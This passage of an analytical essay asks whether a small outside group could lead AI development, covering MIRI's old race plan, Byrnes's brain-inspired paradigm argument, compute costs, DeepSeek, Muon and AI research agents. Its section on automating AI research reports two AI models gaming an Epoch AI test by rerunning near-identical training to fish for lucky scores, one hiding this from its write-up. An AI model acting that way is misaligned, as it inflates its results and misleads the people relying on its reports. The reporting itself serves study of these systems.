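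Christiano has made a related criticism. He disagreed with Hanson on some points, but he thought Hanson came out of the debate looking better than Yudkowsky on how suddenly AI would improve and whether a small group could get far ahead of its competitors.

Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he was about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast and not much older when he made the one about AI. He has asked people to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. The AI forecast was also explicitly a guess, and 2020 was not an absurd latest date to give in 2001, when nobody knew how fast hardware would improve or how many talented people would enter the field. One defender objected that anybody's record looks bad if a critic collects only the mistakes. Garfinkel had acknowledged that he chose the examples because they were mistakes, and that a full review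 would be more favorable.

His supporters answered that disowning a prediction doesn't remove it from the record. This is true, but people who learn from their mistakes deserve more trust than people who repeat them. Some of his statements most relevant to outside groups came later. Yudkowsky was about 25 when he described his plans for a small, brilliant team, 29 during the written debate with Hanson, and 31 when he described the team in the basement. Although youth is a good excuse for the dates he gave in 2001, it doesn't excuse his belief in small teams nearly as well, because he held that belief for at least ten more years.

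The defenders argue more plausibly that this belief is still untested, since a small group could still find a method that needs little compute. But since 2008 well-funded teams have made the large advances, and anyone who held Yudkowsky's view would have expected the opposite. His predictions about the pace of AI have been better since then, as the bet about the Mathematical Olympiad showed.

### Looking back on the race

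Wei Dai, who had argued against the institute's plan since 2004, criticized it again in late 2025. He thought the plan of about 2013, to build a world-changing Friendly AI before anyone else built a dangerous one, would have been bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy.

His main reason is that a small team could never be confident it had found every safety problem, because some are hard to see and even harder to explain to somebody else. A careful team would therefore refuse to switch the AI on, making the project pointless, and a team that switched it on anyway would be reckless. In a follow-up discussion, also titled *Relitigating the race to build friendly AI*, Dai compared this with cryptography, where people have broken systems years after a security proof was published because an assumption in the proof was wrong. Cryptography has a large research community with every incentive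 to find such errors, which a small team working quickly and in secret would lack.

The plan also depended on new and controversial philosophy. Dai argued in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013) that, judging by past attempts, a small team was very unlikely to have complete and correct answers to a wide range of philosophical problems. He recalls asking Yudkowsky who would catch his mistakes if he was the only philosopher on the team. Dai also objected that a small group would end up with enormous power, that most people would not have trusted it, and that the plan would encourage others to race, as he thinks DeepMind and OpenAI did.

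Steven Byrnes, who expects superintelligence to need new ideas more than huge amounts of compute, argued the other side, partly as devil's advocate. He took the plan's defenders to mean that it was very bad but every alternative was worse, so listing its faults didn't settle anything. He expected a large international project to have most of the same faults. He also doubted that MIRI's attempt to build AI had done much to start the race. He suspected that Hassabis expected MIRI to fail and thought of it as a safety organization, and he noted that DeepMind had chosen a very different technical direction. MIRI may well have sped up AI by giving talks and introducing people to investors, but it could have done that without trying to build anything.

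People who were there disagree about how seriously MIRI took the plan. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had spent hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade. He thought its strategy had nearly always been to work on alignment, build up a research field and help important decision-makers think more clearly, with the secret research as a possible exception. Others cited a video from 2011 or earlier in which Yudkowsky describes building a Friendly AI as the institute's mission. After rereading the old discussions, Habryka was more convinced that there had been a real debate about simply building it. He also thought Yudkowsky had always given Dai's view a substantial chance of being right.

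Another participant argued that trying was reasonable as long as the team would stop if it found no solution, and MIRI did stop. Dai was less reassured and thought it was lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas were so far from working, because a team that nearly succeeded might have gone ahead with a flawed design. If he is right, the qualities that let an outside group ignore the consensus also make it less likely to notice when it should stop.

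Byrnes's distinction also affects the score. If Legg's history is accurate, the institute probably advanced AI capabilities more through one talk and one introduction than through all its work on Flare and seed AI designs.

### The missing projects

DeepMind and OpenAI are famous because they succeeded. Cyc and MIRI failed, but they left a much fuller record than most failed projects because their founders wrote a great deal and other people found the projects interesting.

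Few people remember Vicarious, which started in California in 2010, the same year as DeepMind. Like DeepMind, it aimed at human-level AI and had money from Thiel and Elon Musk. Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg also invested. In 2013 it announced a program that could solve the distorted-letter puzzles websites use to keep out bots. In 2022 a robotics company owned by Google's parent bought it for a reported $100 million, less than investors had put in. An investor comparing Vicarious and DeepMind in 2012 would have had trouble telling which would succeed.

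In 2017 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute tried to list every active project that aimed at AGI, and found 45. If DeepMind and OpenAI were the only ones that began as independent groups and went on to lead the field, the success rate is 2 out of 45, or about 4%. The rate for outside groups could be higher, because some of the 45 belonged to large companies or universities from the start, or lower, because the list leaves out projects such as Webmind that had already closed.

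Even this rate says little about what a group can do while it is small.

| Result | Date | Money behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind's Atari program | December 2013 | Tens of millions of dollars from private investors |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | March 2016 | Google |
| First GPT | June 2018 | About $135 million from donors over several years |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Microsoft's $1 billion as well |
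| ChatGPT | November 2022 | About $3 billion from Microsoft by then |

The Atari program and the first GPT are the best evidence for small teams. Both impressed specialists, but neither came close to transforming the world, and they mainly helped their makers attract money for the next step. Some newer AI companies have skipped this stage by raising billions of dollars before they had a product. In 2012, the better prediction about DeepMind was that it would soon persuade somebody very rich to pay for its growth. A prediction that it would make major advances as a small independent company would have been mostly wrong.

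## What a small group would need today

No small group can afford to train a leading language model. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on infrastructure and computing power in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. A group with a few million dollars needs something that is cheap to discover but still makes a large difference. That could be an improvement to language models or a new basic approach to building AI.

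Steven Byrnes argues in detail that a new paradigm could put a small group ahead of everyone else. He hopes this won't happen soon, because he expects the result to be a dangerous superintelligence.

### Byrnes's argument from the brain

In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Byrnes argues that a fairly simple algorithm can learn almost anything, and that language models use a worse one. He regards the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, as one fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Like Yudkowsky in the debate with Hanson, Byrnes points to the small human genome and the short evolutionary distance between chimpanzees and people. He also notes that one brain design let people invent farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah.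 He doubts that language models will ever found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help.

The brain shows that such an algorithm is possible, but not that anyone is close to finding it. Byrnes admits that people have spent decades and billions of dollars on the problem, and that the dozens of theories about the cortex's layers all contradict one another. One commenter doubted that much is missing, citing the neuroscientist Beren Millidge's view that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter also pointed out that several newer network designs do about as well as the transformer, which suggests that scale matters more than design.

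Byrnes also expects the new paradigm to need very little compute. He guesses that human-level AI could learn from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²². An H100, a common AI chip, manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. Ten of them would need

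2 × 10²² / (10 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 58 days. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, close to the median for the chip it used. At that price the run would cost about $28,000, and a hundred failed attempts would add $2.8 million.

Some of Byrnes's other figures are more optimistic. He expects training on about ten H100s to take a couple of weeks, which implies a four-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. He also suggests many months for a single gaming card, but at perhaps 10¹⁴ operations a second, the card would need more than six years to do 2 × 10²² FLOP. Another commenter estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime. That much compute would have cost roughly $200,000 in 2025. A small company could afford any of these, but all of these estimates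 depend on somebody finding an algorithm about as efficient as the brain's, and Byrnes doesn't defend his estimate in the post.

Byrnes's boldest claim is that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive that language models can't, only 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate it from superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, the same gap takes millions of person-years. Byrnes expects this last stretch to take two years at most, and possibly a single training run. He thinks other researchers would still consider the new approach a curiosity shortly before it begins.

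Byrnes reasons that language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but does little to help them go beyond what people know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, like AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing itself. Getting such a system to the level of a skilled human is hard, but Byrnes thinks the methods that get it there will take it further with little extra research. Its developers could also make it larger and faster and run many copies. He can't think of anything that would delay them for long, and if they got stuck, they could consult some 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

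If so few resources are enough, many other people have them too. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of people or organizations could train such an AI once they know the method. With 10,000 equally good competitors, each has a 0.0001 chance of being first, a two-hundredth of the invented 0.02 in the earlier chain. Fewer people would be on the right track before the method is known. But Byrnes thinks progress depends on researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their results, so a group that builds on this work has rivals who read the same papers.

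### Would weaker versions come first?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, replied in the comments that he expects the first working versions of any new paradigm to be inefficient. So if a superintelligence will one day fit on a gaming card, someone with a large cluster of chips can get impressive results earlier from a cruder version of the same method. He thinks that more than a year before a gaming card is enough, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. People could also combine early versions with language models, which would make progress more gradual.

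A simple central idea doesn't guarantee quick development either. Greenblatt thought a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, but the research behind them took many years.

He also questioned how small the step past human level is. By his estimate, AlphaZero gained two to four standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute, measured against the spread of ability among human Go players. A skilled player might be 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program 7.5. He put the compute needed to cover that gap at 30 to 300 times the starting amount. For AI in general he expected a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase near the level of top humans. At that rate, the same gap would take

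10^(5.5 / 1.2) ≈ 38,000 times as much compute.

Suppose ten chips take 58 days to produce an AI at the level of a skilled human. Going well beyond the best humans in another 58 days would take 300 to 3,000 chips by the Go estimate, and 380,000 by the general one. Renting 3,000 chips for that long costs about $8 million, which a startup could raise, but 380,000 would cost over $1 billion. Byrnes expects algorithms to improve quickly, which would reduce these numbers.

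Byrnes answered that he doesn't deny there will be weaker versions. He starts counting his 30 person-years only when the new AI does something that language models can't, and he thinks its developers will have nearly finished by then. He also doubted that combining it with language models would help. Researchers already know about the other useful parts of the brain, such as learning from rewards, and he thinks the missing part is the cortex. When a smart person hears a remark that makes no sense, they ask what it means. Byrnes thinks giving them a reflex to repeat it in similar situations would make them learn worse. Greenblatt replied that people do learn from one another, and that designers only need some way to use human data, whether or not the brain uses it the same way.

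Byrnes then compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, which were fairly good but were overtaken by a different method. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison supports his own side. It implies that language models will automate a substantial part of human work before a new paradigm beats the best humans over a year or two. It also implies that the new paradigm will use vast amounts of compute, since AlphaGo had Google behind it.

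Another participant objected that evolution keeps a change only if it is useful right away. If the brain's algorithm combines, say, 20 innovations, each must have helped when it appeared, so an AI with half of them should already do something useful. A reply compared copying the brain's algorithm to copying a steam engine. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but somebody who takes a finished engine apart and copies the pieces may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

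The steam engine shows how progress could be sudden, but a small group would also have to be the one to add the last missing piece, and a rival with ten thousand times as many chips would have to be unable to get an incomplete version working first. Byrnes's answers make sudden progress plausible, but they do less to explain why the rival's extra compute wouldn't help.

### Did language models improve through ideas or scale?

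Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagreed about how long it takes to make a new method efficient. Language models offer a test because researchers have tracked their algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach the same capability, through better algorithms or data. By several estimates, this compute falls by a factor of about three or four each year. Byrnes asked Greenblatt what the improvements were, and later looked into it himself.

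His answer, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* from February 2026, is that apart from the transformer itself and well-chosen settings for it, better learning algorithms have saved less than a factor of ten since 2018. He attributes the rest largely to better data, to methods for handling longer texts and to tuning programs for particular chips. As a check, he used nanochat, a small language model by the programmer Andrej Karpathy that cost $73 to train and matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 in 2019. That is a saving of about 600 times, which Byrnes splits up as

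6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (tuning for the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600.

The split is mostly guesswork. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, and he raised his estimate for learning algorithms from 3–5x to 10x after readers objected. In the discussion *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, one of the researchers whose work he relied on noted that they had deliberately left several important innovations out of it.

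Byrnes takes this history as modest support for the view that researchers soon learn to use a method about as efficiently as they can. If he is right, a new paradigm could mature quickly, which makes a sudden advance more likely. But rivals who learned the central idea would also catch up quickly, so the first group would be less likely to keep a long lead.

He relied most on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). An earlier estimate had found that algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. This seems to be because some innovations save a larger proportion of compute at larger scales. The largest of these was the change from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers. Innovations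 that save the same proportion at every scale make up less than a tenth of the total gain when extrapolated to the largest recent models, according to MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

Suppose a new design halves the compute needed for a run of 10¹⁸ FLOP, and its efficiency advantage doubles with each tenfold increase in scale. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the design is 2 × 2⁶ = 128 times as efficient as the old one. A small group that can afford only the smaller run sees a twofold gain, which is easy to mistake for the effect of a badly tuned baseline, while a company that tries the design on the larger run sees the 128-fold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that such algorithms could support either side of the argument over whether AI will rapidly improve its own software.

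An idea that is useful at a large scale can still be cheap to discover. The eight researchers who published the transformer in 2017 trained their larger model for three and a half days on eight chips, which many universities could have afforded. But they worked at Google, and OpenAI arguably gained more from the idea than they did.

### DeepSeek, Muon and a very small network

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, became the most famous recent example of a small competitor when it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Many people concluded that a little-known team had matched the American companies for less than $6 million. That figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which covers V3, the model R1 was built on. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed $2 an hour. DeepSeek later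 said that turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000.

The report states that its figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also treats the chips as rented by the hour, although DeepSeek had its own cluster of 2,048. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. The report also lists well over a hundred contributors. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "Money has never been the problem for us" and notes that he named the American ban on exporting advanced chips as the problem instead.

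DeepSeek was still unusually efficient. Meta's Llama 3.1 needed 11 times as many chip-hours, on better chips, and performed no better. But DeepSeek did this mainly by using known ideas very well. V3 is a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its connections for each word. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied the usual formulas to a model of this design and predicted 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. So a newcomer with a lot of money and good engineers could nearly catch up with the leaders, but DeepSeek did not find a way to train a model with much less computing than the usual formulas predict.

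Muon, an optimizer from late 2024, is a better example of what a few people can do. Keller Jordan, then an independent researcher, developed it with several collaborators for a public contest to train a copy of GPT-2 as fast as possible. The change that an optimizer proposes for one layer of a network at each step of training is a table of numbers, or matrix, which mathematicians can split into separate directions of change with different strengths:

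*M* = *U* Σ *V*ᵀ.

Here Σ holds the strength of each direction. A few strong directions usually dominate, so the network learns little from the others. Muon replaces the matrix with approximately *UV*ᵀ, so directions with strengths of 100, 10 and 1 would all count equally. Muon made training in the contest about 1.35 times as fast as the previous record.

Jordan announced Muon in a blog post, without a formal paper, and OpenAI soon hired him. In February 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that Muon, with some adjustments, needed only about half the compute of the standard optimizer. It then trained Kimi K2, a model with a trillion connections, using a version of Muon. The careful comparison of optimizers described earlier found smaller gains that shrank as models grew, so the true saving is uncertain. Either way, outsiders found something that the large companies had missed and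 that took little compute to test. Their rivals could use it within months, and nobody became dominant because of it.

Many cheap experiments have added up to a large gain in the contest. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that contributors have set 77 records since May 2024 and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. At $2 an hour for each of the contest's eight chips, a record run now costs less than 40 cents. Few other problems in AI give a small group such quick and cheap feedback.

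Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung in Montreal, published the Tiny Recursive Model in October 2025 as the sole author. The model has only 7 million connections and cost less than $500 to train. It keeps a draft answer and some working notes, and repeatedly uses the same two layers to update the notes and then the answer. It solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver must work out a rule from a few coloured grids, and 8% in the harder ARC-AGI-2. It beat several leading language models of the time, which were many thousands of times larger.

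Unlike those models, it can only solve the type of puzzle it was trained on. General language models have also far outscored it, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scoring over 50% on the harder test only two months later. An earlier model that inspired this one came from a startup, Sapient Intelligence, which credited that model's success to a brain-like division into fast and slow parts. The test's organizers found that this division contributed little and that repeatedly refining the answer mattered much more. A small group can get a real result and still be wrong about the reason, which matters if it plans to scale the idea up.

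### Companies that want to replace language models

Investors have begun to fund other paradigms long before they work. Yann LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs to build AI that learns to predict how the world behaves rather than the next word. *Beyond scaling*, by the blogger auryth, describes this as a $1.03 billion bet against language models. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn from their own experience, and raised about $1.1 billion in 2026. Flapping Airplanes, whose founders are much less famous, raised $180 million in January 2026 to look for methods that learn from far less data. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, co-founded Ndea in 2025 to combine neural networks with programs that write other programs.

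None of these companies has yet produced a system that competes with the best language models. That is only weak evidence against them, since OpenAI took two and a half years to produce its first GPT.

Their funding is better evidence of an unknown group's chances. Byrnes expects the winning approach to look irrelevant until shortly before the end, while Christiano's crowded-field model implies that people with money notice promising alternatives early. Investors have put more than $2 billion into two such companies that had no products, mainly because of who founded them. An outside group with a new paradigm therefore competes with well-funded dissenters as well as the companies that build language models. But LeCun's $1.03 billion would cover only about ten days of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, so even these companies are small if the new paradigm turns out to need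 scale.

### Can AI agents do the work?

AI agents might give outsiders the labour they lack. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* describes a month in which people directed AI agents in research on computer models of living cells. The research cost $7,703, including $4,040 for 2,020 chip-hours and about $3,300 for the agents' use of two DeepSeek models. Employing one researcher for a month costs more than that in most rich countries.

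Agents are already good at making many small improvements to something they can measure. An agent that Karpathy ran on nanochat tried about 700 changes in about two days and found about 20 that helped, which together made training about 11% faster. Prime Intellect, an AI company, has run 18 models on a version of the GPT-2 contest for up to eight days at a time, but it is not strongly convinced that methods from such contests would work in real training.

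Inventing a method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to test this directly. Epoch AI picked a recent human invention, a technique by which a language model learns from its own past mistakes, and asked two leading models that had never seen it to devise something as good. Each model had 3,000 chip-hours, worth about $6,000 at $2 an hour, and no internet access.

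OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Its method made training much slower, and correcting for this lowers the figure to 15%. Sol also seems to have copied older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol didn't mention the repeats in its write-up. Two newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training also fell short, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty.

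This evidence comes from one task, and Owen and Bye stress how fast the models are improving. For now, agents can do much of a small group's engineering, but somebody still has to choose the idea and check the results. A group with few experts may find the checking hardest, because the write-ups made weak methods look new and useful.

Even perfect AI agents would help a small group's rivals at least as much as the group itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that OpenAI has used GPT-5.6 Sol, with little instruction, to carry out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, notes that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has risen sharply.

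Agents also make money more important for competing. Suppose a team of ten has $5 million a year and faces a company with 1,000 researchers and $40 billion a year for compute, which is roughly Anthropic's current rate. If people do the research, the team has a hundredth of the company's labour. If agents do it, the team can afford one eight-thousandth as much labour, or one two-thousandth even if only a quarter of the company's money goes to research. Agents make a small group more productive, but the richer side will usually win on problems that both sides can simply pay agents to solve.

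Byrnes expects language models to remain tools, much like a search engine, and doubts that they will find the next paradigm. That would be better for a small group, because finding it would still depend on human insight. If he is wrong, whoever can run the most agents will probably find it.

### How long a lead lasts

A small group that found the new method first would still have to stay ahead long enough for its lead to matter, and recent leads in AI have been short. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best model anyone can download is about as good at cybersecurity as the best private models were six or seven months earlier.

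Matching an existing model's capability also takes much less compute than reaching it first. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that once a model reaches a given capability, the training compute needed to match it falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At those rates, a rival who follows six months later needs between a quarter and an eighth as much compute. A commenter objected that the estimate depends heavily on a few wasteful models, such as xAI's Grok 3, which were easy to improve on. Without them, the commenter expected a yearly factor closer to the usual estimate of about three. Even at that rate, the compute needed would fall by over 40% in six months.

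These figures are for models that rivals could study or at least use. A secret project might keep its lead longer if nobody leaves and no outsider guesses the idea.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander argues that the large companies would take over a new paradigm almost at once. He thinks they won't risk switching while language models keep improving with scale, but that if this stops, they will spend a few months trying the alternatives they already know about and then continue from where they left off. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but most of that time went into scaling up, and the companies now have the chips.

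Alexander also estimates when a new paradigm might arrive, using a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. If the last comparable advance was *a* years ago, the chance of another within *t* years is *t* / (*a* + *t*). The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of a new paradigm within three years (3 / 12). The rule is crude and doesn't predict who will make the advance.

Whether a lead of six months is enough depends on how long the last stretch takes. If it takes two years, rivals have time to notice, copy the method and use far more compute. A company with 100,000 chips could train 10,000 variants at once in the two months the small group needs to train one. If the last stretch is a single training run, the group could have a superintelligence before anyone reacts. Byrnes considers both possible. He also thinks a group that kept its method secret and used up its lead on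 safety testing could slow things down by months at best.
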